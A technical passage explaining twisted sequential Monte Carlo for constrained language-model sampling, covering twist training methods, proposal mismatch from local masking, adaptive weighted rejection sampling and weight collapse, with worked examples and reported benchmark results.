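Computing S requires a twist for every token in the vocabulary. A network can compute them all at once if it outputs one number per possible next token, as a language model does. The potential is usually too slow to evaluate for every token. A toxicity classifier, for example, would have to run tens of thousands of times to compare all the possible last tokens. Zhao and colleagues therefore train the network to approximate φ for the last token too, run the real classifier only on the N finished texts, and correct for the difference in the final weight.

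The extra computation depends on the size of the twist function's network. Zhao and colleagues first tried a single new output layer on the frozen base model, which added almost no computation but gave worse results. A three-layer network on top of the base model generally did well with little extra computation. A separate copy of the whole model did better on some tasks, but it roughly doubles the computation for each token because generation needs two forward passes, one for p and one for ψ. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) describes the same trade-off between capacity and speed.

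The twist-induced proposal is optimal only for a sampler that resamples after every token. If the sampler resamples after every five tokens, the ideal proposal would choose all five together, in proportion to their probability under p times the twist at the end of the block. That requires summing over every possible block of five tokens, and a normal vocabulary has too many to compute.

### Scores that resemble a twist

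Several other kinds of model can score a partial text, and it is easy to mistake them for twists.

A reward model trained only on complete texts scores a fragment as if nothing more were coming. For example, a computer program with an open bracket does not compile, so a check for finished programs gives it 0. But if the language model nearly always closes the bracket and finishes the program correctly, the optimal twist is close to 1. According to Zhao and colleagues, a decoding method that Khanov and colleagues published in 2024 applies a reward model for full texts to partial ones without modification.

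The expected reward of a partial text is closer to a twist, but when the target is σ ∝ p exp(β r), the optimal twist is the average of exp(β r) over the text's possible completions. The controlled-decoding method of Mudgal and colleagues (2023) instead learns the average of r and then exponentiates it. Suppose every completion of one partial text has reward 0.5, while half the completions of another have reward 1 and half have reward 0. Both texts have an expected reward of 0.5, but at β = 5 the optimal twist is e^2.5 ≈ 12 for the first and (e⁵ + 1)/2 ≈ 75 for the second. Relative to p, the target therefore gives the second about six times as much weight as the first.

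A partial text whose reward is still uncertain is worth more than the average reward of its completions, because the sampler can steer later tokens toward the better completions. In reinforcement learning, this worth is called the soft value. It is the highest average reward that further steering can reach, after subtracting the KL penalty for that steering. It equals (1/β) log ψ*, so a soft value function is a twist on a logarithmic scale. The expected reward, by contrast, is correct only if steering stops after the current token. Zhao and colleagues say it is unclear whether a sampler that uses the expected reward at every token approaches any natural target distribution. Its practical advantage is that the same trained scorer works for every β, while a twist network has to take β as an input or be retrained.

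Whether a process reward model is a twist depends on its training labels. If the labels record how often the base model reached the right answer from each partial solution, the reward model estimates the optimal twist ψ* directly. If they record whether each step is correct, it estimates step correctness, which can differ from the base model's chance of success. A weak model may write three correct steps of a proof and still be unlikely to finish it, and a strong one may make an error that it usually corrects. The optimal twist depends on the base model, so even a reward model trained on success rates becomes inaccurate when used with a different base model.

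### Four ways to train a twist

The most direct way to estimate ψ* is to complete the partial text several times with the base model and average the potentials. This is slow, since running four completions at every step for ten particles of 20 tokens each would require 7,600 extra tokens to produce 200. The estimate is also uninformative when success is rare. After token A in the two-branch example, there is a 96% chance that all four completions fail, which makes the estimate zero. Training a network in advance to estimate ψ* moves most of the computation out of generation.

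Zhao and colleagues compare four training methods, including their own, contrastive twist learning (CTL).

| Method | What the network learns to do | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| CTL | Make πₜ match σₜ at every length t | Samples from σ, exact or approximate, and weighted samples from the current πₜ |
| Soft Q-learning | Satisfy the one-step recursion, with φ at the end | Partial texts from any source, and the potential of complete ones |
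| SIXO | Tell the beginnings of texts from σ apart from those of texts from p | Samples from σ and from p |
| FUDGE | Predict whether a partial text will end up passing | Completions written by the base model, scored with φ |

CTL minimises the sum of KL(σₜ‖πₜ) over all lengths t. Only two parts of each term depend on the network: minus the average of log ψ under σₜ, and log Zₜ. The gradient of log Zₜ is the average gradient of log ψ under πₜ. Training therefore moves the network's parameters in the direction

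(average gradient of log ψ under σₜ) − (average gradient of log ψ under πₜ).

The first term raises the twist on the beginnings of texts from the target, called positive samples. The second lowers it on partial texts sampled using the current twist, called negative samples. Suppose ψ starts at 1 for both tokens in the two-branch example. Then 91% of the positive samples start with B, but only 10% of the negative samples do, so training raises the twist of B and lowers that of A. The two terms balance when ψ is 90 times as large for B as for A, which is the ratio of 0.9 to 0.01.

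Positive samples are hard to get because they must come from σ, and sampling from σ is the problem the twist is meant to solve. Rejection sampling gives exact samples if Z is not too small. Otherwise, Zhao and colleagues draw complete texts using the current, partly trained twist and weight them by their true potential. Each weighted text provides a positive sample at every length, cut off after the first token, the second, and so on. The negative samples can come from the same proposal, but their weights use the current twist of the partial text instead of the potential of the complete text.

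Training can fail to start under a hard constraint. If no text in the batch satisfies the constraint, the weights on the positive samples are all zero, and the network learns nothing until a text passes by chance. Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem in their comparison of methods by using potentials that vary smoothly, such as a classifier's probability.

The same shortage of successes affects simulations in physics. *Foresight* (Fan, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) trains twists to estimate how often a molecule changes from one shape to another. It starts simulations in the rare final shape and lets them relax towards the common one. The simulated laws of motion are reversible, so these paths, read backwards, are exact samples of the rare transition. Text generation is not reversible, but a similar trick works for infilling, where the model must write a passage that leads into a given ending.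 The base model writes a longer text, and its last few words are treated as the given ending. The part before them is then an exact sample from σ for that ending.

Soft Q-learning needs no samples from σ. It penalises the squared difference between log ψ of a partial text and the log of the average twist of its extensions, holding those twists fixed. At the end of the text, it penalises the difference between log ψ and log φ. Information about success therefore enters at the last token and spreads backwards one position at a time. This loss works poorly for hard constraints, because log φ is minus infinity for every text that fails.

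SIXO, introduced by Lawson and colleagues in 2022, turns the problem into classification. A perfect classifier trained on equal numbers of beginnings from σ and from p gives each beginning odds of σₜ/p in favour of σ, and this ratio equals ψ*/Z. In the two-branch example, the odds are 0.10 for A and 9.1 for B, again a ratio of 90. SIXO draws its negative samples directly from the base model, so they are exact, unlike those of CTL.

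FUDGE (Yang and Klein, 2021) is also a classifier, but it predicts whether a partial text will end up passing. Its training completions must come from the base model, because a classifier trained on another model's completions would learn that model's chance of success. FUDGE does not require samples from σ, but when success is rare, nearly all its training examples are failures.

### Why the direction of the KL divergence matters

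CTL and SIXO learn from samples of the target. CTL minimises KL(σₜ‖πₜ), the mass-covering direction of the KL divergence, which heavily penalises a twist that gives very little probability to partial texts common under σ.

Suppose half of the texts in σ start one way and half another, and the twisted target gives the second kind a share of only 1%. KL(σₜ‖πₜ) is then 1.61, and it grows without limit as that share falls towards zero. The opposite direction, KL(πₜ‖σₜ), is 0.64 and cannot exceed log 2 (0.69), even if the second kind disappears. A network trained to minimize KL(πₜ‖σₜ) could therefore lose half of the target with only a modest penalty.

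The two directions also give very different values for the opposite mistake. If πₜ spends half of its probability on partial texts that cannot succeed and otherwise matches σₜ, KL(σₜ‖πₜ) is only 0.69, while KL(πₜ‖σₜ) is infinite. This mistake is much less serious for SMC, because later steps can drop a bad particle but cannot recover a good one that is gone. Zhao and colleagues therefore prefer the mass-covering direction, hoping that it keeps a poorly trained early twist from pruning partial texts that would have scored well. The argument is plausible, but it is about the training objective, and a network can still miss parts of the target that its positive samples never contained.

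### How close the trained samplers came

Zhao and colleagues measured how far the twist-induced proposals were from σ when each generated a single text without resampling. For comparison, they included two methods that train a proposal without a twist. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, minimises KL(q‖σ), and distributional policy gradient (DPG) minimises KL(σ‖q).

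DPG's network has the same form as a twist network, but its scores are not valid twists. A proposal only has to compare possible next tokens after the same beginning. Multiplying all the scores that follow token A by ten would not change the proposal's token probabilities, but resampling with these scores would keep far too many texts starting with A.

There were three tasks:

- Toxic stories: a model with 33 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories, continued "Once upon a time, there was a" for 20 tokens. The potential was a classifier's probability that the text was toxic.
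- Sentiment: GPT-2 Medium continued "I bought this" for 10 tokens, with a classifier's probability of a one-star review as the potential.
- Infilling: the story model wrote 15 tokens to connect the same opening to a given 10-token ending. The results are averages over 2,000 endings.

The table gives the KL divergences, where lower is better. Measuring them requires an accurate estimate of Z, which Zhao and colleagues obtained by bounding Z from both sides.

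| Method | Toxic: KL(q‖σ) | Toxic: KL(σ‖q) | Sentiment: KL(q‖σ) | Sentiment: KL(σ‖q) | Infilling: KL(q‖σ) | Infilling: KL(σ‖q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTL | 1.11 | 1.07 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 23.93 | 8.87 |
| Soft Q-learning | 1.52 | 1.42 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 31.35 | 14.96 |
| SIXO | 1.71 | 1.98 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 20.34 | 7.43 |
| FUDGE | 3.24 | 2.00 | 1.01 | 0.77 | 60.93 | 19.85 |
| DPG (no twist) | 1.09 | 1.12 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 13.27 | 4.90 |
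| PPO (no twist) | 0.98 | 1.32 | 1.04 | 0.87 | 19.37 | 14.07 |

On sentiment, CTL had the lowest KL divergence in both directions. On toxic stories, PPO had the lowest KL(q‖σ), which it minimises, and CTL had the lowest KL(σ‖q), narrowly ahead of DPG. On infilling, DPG was clearly best in both directions, and SIXO also beat CTL.

Zhao and colleagues attribute DPG's better performance to the exact samples from σ that infilling provides. CTL also had these samples, but it had to approximate its negative samples, and it used only four negative samples per ending to keep the batch size equal. They conclude that DPG may be preferable when exact samples are available, and CTL otherwise.

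Another experiment supports only part of this advice. In shorter training runs on toxic stories, DPG had a lower KL(σ‖q) than CTL both with exact samples (1.50 against 2.68) and with the same number of approximate samples (2.48 against 3.22). CTL apparently needed the longer runs of the main comparison to catch up. On sentiment, CTL did better with approximate samples (0.60 against 0.69), and the two were close with exact ones.

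On infilling, the size of the KL divergences matters more than how the methods rank. For samplers that do not resample, Fan and colleagues give a lower bound on the number of samples needed to estimate Z to a fixed relative error. The bound grows exponentially with KL(σ‖q), through the factor e^KL − 1, which is about 2 for CTL on toxic stories, 130 for DPG on infilling and 7,100 for CTL on infilling. The difference between DPG and CTL on infilling is visible in their texts. Given the ending "others and make them feel safe", DPG's passage finished with "Mia loved to help", which fits, and CTL's finished with "Mia liked to", which does not.

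A trained twist can also work well and expose a fault in the potential. When the potential was the classifier's probability raised to the tenth power, a sampler with a CTL twist wrote a longer story that the classifier rated 88% likely to be toxic. In it, a girl called Lily gets her thumb stuck in her shoe and has to go to hospital. Few readers would call the story toxic, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that the score comes from words such as "suck", "hurt" and "scared".

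These experiments from 2024 used models that were tiny even then, and the texts in the comparison were 10 to 20 tokens long. A twist for a long answer has to predict much further ahead, so the ranking may not hold for the models in use today.

### Later work and diffusion models

Later work on ordinary language models keeps the CTL objective but changes the training around it, for instance by self-distillation in *Improving Constrained Language Generation via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025). Much of the work from 2026 concerns diffusion models. A masked diffusion model starts with a row of blanks and fills in some at each step, anywhere in the text. A partial text therefore has gaps, but its optimal twist is still the average potential of its finished versions. *Twist, Don't Tilt* (2026) defines it this way, as the expected final weight if the model completes the remaining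 steps unaided. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) notes that with the optimal twist, the proposal matches the target and the remaining weight is constant.

Samplers for discrete diffusion models have usually estimated the twist by completing each partial text several times. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Distribution Matching for Amortized Sequential Monte Carlo in Discrete Diffusion*, replace these completions with a trained network and use the same mass-covering objective as CTL. Each positive sample provides more training examples in diffusion than in left-to-right generation, because a finished text has only one beginning of each length, but its words can be blanked out in many ways, each giving a valid example. Kim and colleagues therefore store good texts and reuse them for many updates,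 which reduces calls to a compute-intensive reward function.

Their twist network is a small addition to the last layer of the diffusion model and adds at most about 5% to the time of a forward pass. They tested it on toxic text, DNA sequences, proteins and answers from LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a diffusion language model. For the same computing time, it generally reached higher rewards than best-of-N, SMC with repeated completions, and a twist trained by regression on samples from the base model. The exception was DNA, where SMC with four completions per estimate did about as well on the reward used for steering, but worse on a second reward that the sampler never used.

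Kim and colleagues attribute the weaker results of regression to its training data. Samples from the base model contain few high-reward texts, so the network is least accurate on those texts, where accuracy matters most for sampling. The comparison supports this explanation, but it measures rewards, not closeness to σ. The diversity results are more relevant to closeness. On toxic text and proteins, models fine-tuned for the reward produced many similar outputs, while the base model with a trained twist reached comparable rewards and kept its outputs varied.

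The optimal twist depends on p and φ but not on the proposal, so a sampler can use the same network when its proposal is a fine-tuned model. Kim and colleagues tried this without retraining the twist, and it further improved the results on toxic text and proteins.

Like CTL, the method depends on good positive samples. Kim and colleagues warn that these can be far from the target when the reward is noisy or rarely above zero, and that a few particles may carry most of the weight if the proposal is poor. All their experiments use graded rewards, and they leave pass-or-fail rewards to future work.

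## Proposals that do not match the target

Proposal mismatch occurs when the proposal q rarely generates texts that are likely under the target σ. Most runs then contain few or none of these texts, and no weighting can make up for that, because a sampler can weight only the texts that its proposal draws. The twist-induced proposal avoids this problem when the twist is accurate, but most systems that constrain a language model's output have no twist and use locally constrained decoding, also known as local masking.

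### What local masking distorts

Commercial services, including OpenAI's, commonly use local masking (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026, *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*). Local masking blocks a token only when no valid text could follow it. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) compares this with exact conditioning, which weights each token by the optimal twist, the probability that the text will end up valid after that token. Masking in effect replaces every nonzero twist with 1, so it treats a token that leads to valid text 1% of the time the same as one that nearly always does.

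Suppose the second token in the two-branch example determines whether the text passes. Masking blocks every failure at the second step, so all its texts are valid. But it samples the first token with the base model's probabilities, so 90% of its texts start with A, compared with 9% under the target.

Importance weights can only partly correct this. The allowed tokens have total probability 0.01 after A and 0.9 after B, so a text starting with B gets 90 times the weight. But in 35% of runs with ten masked texts, none of the texts starts with B. Averaged over all runs, reweighting returns a text starting with B about 61% of the time, when it should be 91%.

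Resampling can't fix the runs that missed B, because no descendant of a text that starts with A can start with B. The effective sample size doesn't show the problem either. All ten particles have the same weight, so it is 10, the highest possible value, even though the estimate of Z is 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

Drawing some texts too often is much less harmful than drawing them too rarely. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives the example of a grammar for strings of five binary digits that accepts all 16 strings starting with 1 but only one starting with 0, namely 00000. A model that gives every string the same probability should produce 00000 one time in 17. With masking it does so half the time, 8.5 times as often as it should, because the first digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and the grammar allows only zeros after a 0. The other 16 strings still get half of the draws, so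 a handful of weighted samples is enough to correct the imbalance. In the two-branch example, the proposal draws the favoured branch only a ninth as often as it should, which takes many more samples to correct.

### How many samples a mismatch costs

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove upper and lower bounds showing that the required number of samples is roughly e^L, where L = KL(σ‖q) is the divergence from the target σ to the proposal q.

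Take any quantity f that lies between 0 and 1, such as whether a text starts with B. With N = e^(L+t) samples, the average error in the estimated mean of f under σ is at most

e^(−t/4) + 2 √P( log(σ(x)/q(x)) > L + t/2 ),

where P is the probability for a text x drawn from σ. With only N = e^(L−t) samples, the chance that the estimate of Z reaches even half its true value is at most

e^(−t/2) + 2 P( log(σ(x)/q(x)) ≤ L − t/2 ).

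The first bound assumes that Z is known, and a companion theorem gives a similar one for self-normalised weights. The second explains the pattern in the failed runs above: with too few samples, the estimate of Z usually comes out too low. (It is still right on average, because a rare run that hits the favoured texts overshoots.)

Both bounds are useful only if log(σ/q) is close to its average, L, for most texts drawn from σ. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that this is fairly common in large systems. But *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) points out that the short version of the rule, "N much larger than e^L", omits this condition.

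For masking in the two-branch example,

L = (1/11) log(0.091/0.9) + (10/11) log(0.909/0.1) ≈ 1.8,

so e^L is about 6. This is a scale and not a safe budget. Six samples miss B 53% of the time, and even 30 samples return it only 85% of the time. With the unmasked base model as the proposal, e^L is 1/Z, or about 10, so masking does help, though not by much.

Masking can also be a good proposal over a long text. Chatterjee and Diaconis give the example of a random path across an n-by-n grid, from one corner to the opposite one, that moves only up or right. The target makes all such paths equally likely. The proposal flips a fair coin at every step until the path reaches an edge, after which only one direction is left. Locally constrained decoding would do exactly this with a model that writes "up" or "right" at random. The required number of samples is of order √(πn)/4, which is only about 14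 for a path of 2,000 steps. Few samples are needed because the coin flips match the target closely until near the end.

When the proposal is slightly wrong at every token, the cost is far higher. Divergences add up along a text, and the sample size grows with the exponential of their sum. If each token contributes 0.1, a text of 100 tokens has L = 10 and needs about 22,000 samples. (This is for weighting complete texts. Resampling along the way can reduce the number, provided that the twists are informative.)

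A third theorem covers rare kinds of text within the target. When the goal is to estimate one kind's share of σ with small relative error, L must be computed for σ restricted to that kind. If the proposal q produces that kind once in a million texts, the estimate needs at least about a million samples, however well q matches the rest of σ.

### A rare constraint with two proposals

Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of the proposal when the base model rarely meets the constraint. They used the small model of children's stories again, but with a hard threshold that set φ to 1 only if the classifier put the story's chance of being toxic above 99%. Finding one such story by rejection sampling can take hundreds of thousands of attempts.

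They trained a twist with CTL and compared two proposals, the base model and the twist-induced proposal, each with and without resampling. To judge the samples, they computed upper and lower bounds on log Z. When the bounds are nearly equal, the samples are close to σ.

With the base model as proposal and no resampling, the sampler usually drew no stories over the threshold. Resampling with the learned twists made the bounds converge, but only with a great many particles. The twist-induced proposal gave near-exact samples with orders of magnitude fewer particles. Adding resampling to it made no visible difference, because the proposal already used all the information in the twists.

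The experiment also eases the worry that twist training cannot start when successes are this rare, since here it started with only approximate positive samples. But the model had just 33 million parameters and the test used one prompt, so it is hard to say how far this carries over to a large model and a long answer.

### Drawing allowed tokens without checking them all

Using masking to build a program's check into the proposal takes a lot of computation, because the check must run on every token in the vocabulary, often more than 100,000, at every step. Precomputed tables make this feasible for many grammars, but not for an arbitrary program. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to draw from the same masked distribution while checking only a few tokens.

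The method draws a token from the base model and checks it. If the token fails, the method removes it from the vocabulary for this step, renormalises, and draws again. The first token that passes is an exact sample from the masked distribution.

SMC also needs the total probability of the allowed tokens, a, as the particle's incremental weight, but the method leaves most of them unchecked. An unbiased estimate of a is enough, because SMC's guarantees still hold if the random weight is correct on average. The number of failed draws provides information about a, but one divided by the total number of draws is a biased estimate. If the allowed tokens have half the probability and tokens are drawn with replacement, this estimate averages 0.69 instead of 0.5.

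The remedy is to keep drawing, from the tokens not yet rejected, until a second token passes, and to use this second token only for the estimate

â = (1 − r) / (n + 1),

where r is the total probability of the tokens rejected before the first success and n is the number of rejections in both rounds. We can check it on a vocabulary with one allowed and one forbidden token, each with probability 0.5. The estimate is 1 when both draws succeed immediately (probability 1/4), 0.5 when the forbidden token turns up in the second round (1/4), and 0.25 when it turns up in the first (1/2). The average is 0.5, as it should be.

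The number of checks depends mainly on how many forbidden tokens are each about as probable as all the allowed tokens combined. There are usually few such tokens, and in the task where Lipkin and colleagues measured the number of checks, the sampler typically checked two or three tokens. They call the method adaptive weighted rejection sampling (AWRS). It gets faster as the base model gets better at the task, because a better model proposes fewer forbidden tokens.

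They tested it on five tasks with versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The scores are accuracies, except for molecules, where they measure drug-likeness.

| Method | Text-to-SQL | JSON | Goal inference | Molecules | Pattern matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, one text | 0.530 | 0.683 | 0.032 | 0.150 | 0.570 |
| Masked proposal, one text, no weights | 0.569 | 0.781 | 0.180 | 0.568 | 0.993 |
| Base model, 10 texts, check at the end | 0.600 | 0.845 | 0.205 | 0.539 | 0.781 |
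| SMC, base model as proposal, 10 particles | 0.596 | 0.866 | 0.479 | 0.549 | 0.796 |
| SMC, AWRS as proposal, 5 particles | 0.608 | 0.903 | 0.528 | 0.568 | 0.990 |

The last two rows have the same target but different proposals. AWRS scored higher on every task with half the particles, but the gap was clearly larger than the margin of error only on pattern matching. On that task, a single AWRS particle beat tens of particles drawn from the base model. Five AWRS particles took nearly twice as long as ten ordinary ones on text-to-SQL, but less time on goal inference and molecules. When Lipkin and colleagues varied the number of particles, AWRS was typically more accurate for the same running time. A pattern-matching text took 0.13 seconds with AWRS, compared with 6.91 seconds with full masking.

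The difference between the second row and the last is the benefit of correcting the mask's bias with several weighted particles. It was large on goal inference, moderate on JSON and text-to-SQL, and absent on the other two tasks. Lipkin and colleagues explain that the check in those two tasks allows a partial text only if some valid ending exists, so masking never reaches a dead end. That is true, but masking never reaches a dead end in the two-branch example either, where its distribution is badly wrong. A score that only checks whether the text matches a pattern would not reveal this error.

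### Masks that look further ahead

Dang and colleagues identify two reasons why masking is a weak proposal. It does not account for the length limit, so a model writing JSON may keep opening braces, each of them legal, until it runs out of tokens. It also does not account for how likely a valid ending is.

Their first method fixes the length problem for constraints that a finite automaton can express. A finite automaton has a fixed set of states, reads one token at a time, and accepts the text if it finishes in an approved state. The method works backwards from the end to tabulate which states can reach an approved state in exactly the number of tokens that remain. The proposal then blocks every token that leads to any other state, so every text it generates is valid within the limit.

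The second method adds probabilities and relies on conditioning being tractable in Markov models. Dang and colleagues train a hidden Markov model, in which each token depends only on a hidden state, to approximate the language model. They combine it with the automaton and use dynamic programming to compute the exact probability, under the Markov model, of a valid ending. The proposal is a weighted blend of the next-token probabilities from the language model and from the conditioned Markov model. The Markov model approximates the language model only crudely, but the importance weights correct for its errors.

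On 500 text-to-SQL questions, the accuracies in per cent were:

| Proposal for SMC | 1 particle | 4 particles | 8 particles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local masking | 59.8 | 65.4 | 67.2 |
| Masking with the length limit | 59.0 | 66.8 | 69.0 |
| Length limit and Markov model | 56.2 | 67.9 | 69.1 |

The most informed proposal does worst with one particle, because there is nothing to reweight and its errors go uncorrected. It does best with four or eight, though the gaps are only one or two points on 500 questions. The results are similar for function calling in JSON, where it scores 71.6% with 16 particles, against 69.7% for local masking. Part of that gap comes from invalid output, since local masking still broke the constraint in almost 5% of cases.

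The faster method seems the better choice here. It slowed generation by 10%, compared with 8% for ordinary masking, while the Markov model made generation 3 to 10 times slower and added only 0.1 points at eight particles. Neither method can be used when the constraint is an arbitrary program or a classifier.

### Moving the base model towards the target

*Improving Constrained Generation in Language Models via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Kim, Nam and Lee, 2025) instead changes the model that the sampler draws from, for constraints that the base model rarely meets. The paper again uses toxic children's stories, with the classifier's probability raised to the tenth power as the potential. Rejection sampling accepts only 0.06% of the base model's stories for this target, compared with 0.99% when the potential is the plain probability.

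Their procedure alternates two steps. It first trains a twist with CTL and generates stories by twisted SMC. It then fine-tunes the language model on those stories, which is called self-distillation because the model learns from its own steered output. The new model, p₁, writes toxic stories more often, so the next twist has more successes to learn from. To keep the target fixed, the procedure replaces the potential with

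φ₁(x) = p(x) φ(x) / p₁(x),

so that p₁ φ₁ = p φ. Without this change, each round would condition an already steered model once more, and the target would drift towards ever more toxic text.

After two rounds, the samples were closer than before to those of σ in average toxicity and variety, and closer than the outputs of two standard methods that fine-tune the model directly on the reward. Later rounds also needed fewer particles to reach a given toxicity.

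KL(σ‖q) for the twist-induced proposal fell only from 7.97 to 7.03 after the first round and to 7.02 after the second. By the rule above, a value of 7.02 still requires about 1,100 samples, but the tests used 50 particles. The reported figures suggest that the unsteered base model was closer to σ by this measure. Its divergence is log(1/Z), about 7.4, plus the average of log φ under σ. Given the average toxicity of 0.913, that average is at most −0.9, so the divergence is at most 6.5.

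Both findings can be true if the trained proposal writes some kinds of toxic story very often and almost never writes others that σ contains. KL(σ‖q) penalises such omissions heavily, but average toxicity does not reflect them. Self-distillation might make the omissions worse, since a kind of story the sampler misses is also missing from the next round's training data. Kim, Nam and Lee did not test for this. Their measure of variety, the average similarity between pairs of stories, would detect a severe collapse but perhaps not the loss of a few rare kinds.

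### A smaller model as the proposal

The proposals so far are meant to be closer to the target than the base model is. Emara and colleagues instead accept a worse proposal because it is faster. They generate blocks of text with a small draft model and weight them with a large one.

The usual way to combine two such models is speculative decoding, in which the large model accepts or rejects the draft token by token and discards everything after the first rejection. The output follows the large model's distribution exactly, so a poor draft model only slows generation. SMC uses blocks of fixed length and discards nothing, so a poor draft model makes the output less accurate. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model as the target, SMC therefore did better with a draft model of 3 billion parameters, while speculative decoding worked best with one of 0.5 billion.

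The error bound for one round of weighting is proportional to (1 + χ²)/N, where N is the number of particles and χ² is the chi-square divergence of the large model from the draft model over the block. The bound grows quickly with block length. If 1 + χ² were 1.1 for each token, independently of the others, it would be 4.6 for a block of 16 tokens, and achieving the same bound would require 4.6 times as many particles as with a draft model that matched the large model exactly.

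In the experiments on a single processor, SMC was 1.1 to 2.5 times as fast as speculative decoding when its accuracy could drop by at most 3 percentage points, and up to 3.4 times as fast when it could drop by 10. Emara and colleagues mention constrained generation only as an extension, in which the weights could also include a potential. The draft model would then have to match σ instead of p, and a small model that approximates the large one well on ordinary text may do much worse on the rare texts that satisfy a hard constraint.

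### Sampling compared with training

If fine-tuning can produce a better proposal, the sampler may no longer be needed. Two studies from 2026 compare SMC with trained alternatives and reach different conclusions.

McCurdy and colleagues use the base model as the proposal in their system, which gets small models to use given English constructions. In their second experiment, Llama 3.1 8B had to continue a dialogue using one to six constructions from a list of 29. Earlier work had tried fine-tuning the model, guiding its tokens with FUDGE classifiers, and both together. A large model, GPT-5.4, wrote the checking programs for SMC, and the researchers repaired some by hand.

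| Method | Constructions produced, average (%) | With six constructions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 53.8 | 42.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 56.2 | 44.7 |
| FUDGE-guided decoding | 69.1 | 65.3 |
| Fine-tuning and FUDGE | 68.5 | 59.5 |
| SMC, 4 particles | 67.5 | 60.3 |
| SMC, 8 particles | 71.6 | 66.7 |
| SMC, 32 particles | 78.1 | 68.2 |

SMC overtook the trained methods at eight particles without any training. The mismatch between proposal and target was mild in this task. A single particle produced 49% of the constructions on average, so resampling often had good beginnings to copy. SMC also used more computation in this comparison, writing 8 or 32 texts where guided decoding wrote one. In a related experiment with 32 particles, the same model produced only 60 words per minute, below the reading speed of a typical learner. McCurdy and colleagues name better proposals as one way to reduce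 the computation.

Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues (2026), in *GrammarRL*, found the opposite on two of three tasks. They train the model by reinforcement learning on its own grammatical outputs, without labelled answers. The reward combines the original model's likelihood of the output given the input with its likelihood of the input given the output. The second likelihood is meant to stop the model from drifting towards generic answers that ignore the input. After training, the model generates one text greedily under the grammar's mask.

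The comparison used a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, with ten particles for the sampling methods. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Method | Translation into sign-language glosses | Classifying abstracts | Finding names in text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking, greedy | 0.339 | 0.386 | 0.434 |
| Importance sampling | 0.302 | 0.442 | 0.511 |
| SMC | 0.236 | – | 0.578 |
| GrammarRL, default setting | 0.554 | 0.400 | 0.577 |

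On glosses (written words that stand for signs), the trained model did best by a wide margin, and SMC did worse than plain masking. On names, SMC and training were level, although training did better (0.621) when its reward setting was chosen on the test data. On abstracts, importance sampling did best, but Tuccio and colleagues reported no result for SMC.

The poor score on glosses may come from the target distribution rather than from a failure of sampling. SMC targets the small model's distribution, reweighted by the grammar and a hand-written check of whether the output covers the words of the source. If most of the probability in that distribution is on bad translations, an accurate sampler will return mostly bad translations. GrammarRL optimises a different objective, so the scores show which method solves the task better but are little evidence of which comes closer to σ. The methods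 also used different potentials, so it is impossible to tell how much resampling contributed.

Training also has a drawback, since each new grammar requires a new training run. Tuccio and colleagues suggest using the trained model as the proposal for SMC. Computing the weights would then require p from the original model for the target and q from the trained model for the correction, so the original model would have to stay in memory and score every particle.

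## Weight collapse and the loss of diversity

A sampler can draw the right kinds of text and still lose most of them before the end in two ways. The first is weight collapse, in which one or a few particles hold nearly all the weight and the rest hardly affect the result. It builds up while the sampler extends its particles without resampling. Resampling is the usual cure, but its side effect is loss of ancestry, in which every particle descends from the same early partial text, so all N finished texts begin with the same words.

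### How fast the weights collapse

The effective sample size (ESS) measures how far the weights have collapsed. When the number of particles, N, is very large, ESS/N is close to the square of the average weight divided by the average of the squared weights.

Suppose each token changes the logarithm of a particle's weight by a random amount with variance 0.05, independently of the other tokens. A typical token then raises or lowers the weight by a factor of about 1.25. Variances add up, so after 200 tokens the log-weights are roughly normal with variance s² = 10. If their mean is m, the average weight is exp(m + s²/2) and the average squared weight is exp(2m + 2s²), which gives

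ESS/N ≈ exp(2m + s²) / exp(2m + 2s²) = exp(−s²) = exp(−10),

or about 1 in 22,000.

The formula holds only for very large N. For a thousand particles it gives an ESS of 0.05, which is impossible because the ESS is never below 1. The computed ESS would typically be around 10, with the heaviest particle holding about a quarter of the weight. Even 10 is too optimistic, because about half of the target's probability lies on texts with more weight than any the sampler has found. The mean log-weight is higher under the target than under the proposal by s², which here is 3.2 standard deviations, and the highest of a thousand draws falls at about the same place.

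By the same formula, the ESS falls to N/2, a common threshold for resampling, after about 14 tokens. A sampler that resamples each time this happens keeps the ESS between N/2 and N, and it resamples about 14 times in 200 tokens.

### How resampling loses ancestors

The algorithm described earlier uses multinomial resampling, which draws each new particle's parent independently. The probability that two new particles have the same parent is the sum of the squared normalized weights, which equals 1/ESS. A resampling step therefore removes more ancestry when the weights have collapsed further.

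At a threshold of N/2, two particles have probability 2/N of sharing a parent in each resampling step. The probability that they still have separate ancestors after k steps is (1 − 2/N)ᵏ. For the 14 steps in the example, this is 4% with 10 particles and 64% with 64. A text of 2,000 tokens would need about 144 steps, after which only 1% of pairs would still have separate ancestors, even with 64 particles.

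The ESS depends only on the weights, so it does not reveal any of this. Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Keep the Lineages Alive*, point out that when a sampler resamples 16 equally weighted particles in this way, only 10.3 of them leave descendants on average, yet the ESS is 16 before and after. The loss shows up in the number of founders, the initial particles that still have descendants. In their 16-particle runs on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, an average of 5.2 founders remained at the end with one diffusion language model (LLaDA-1.5) and 1.06 with another (Dream-7B).

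### Long texts, sharp targets and early scores

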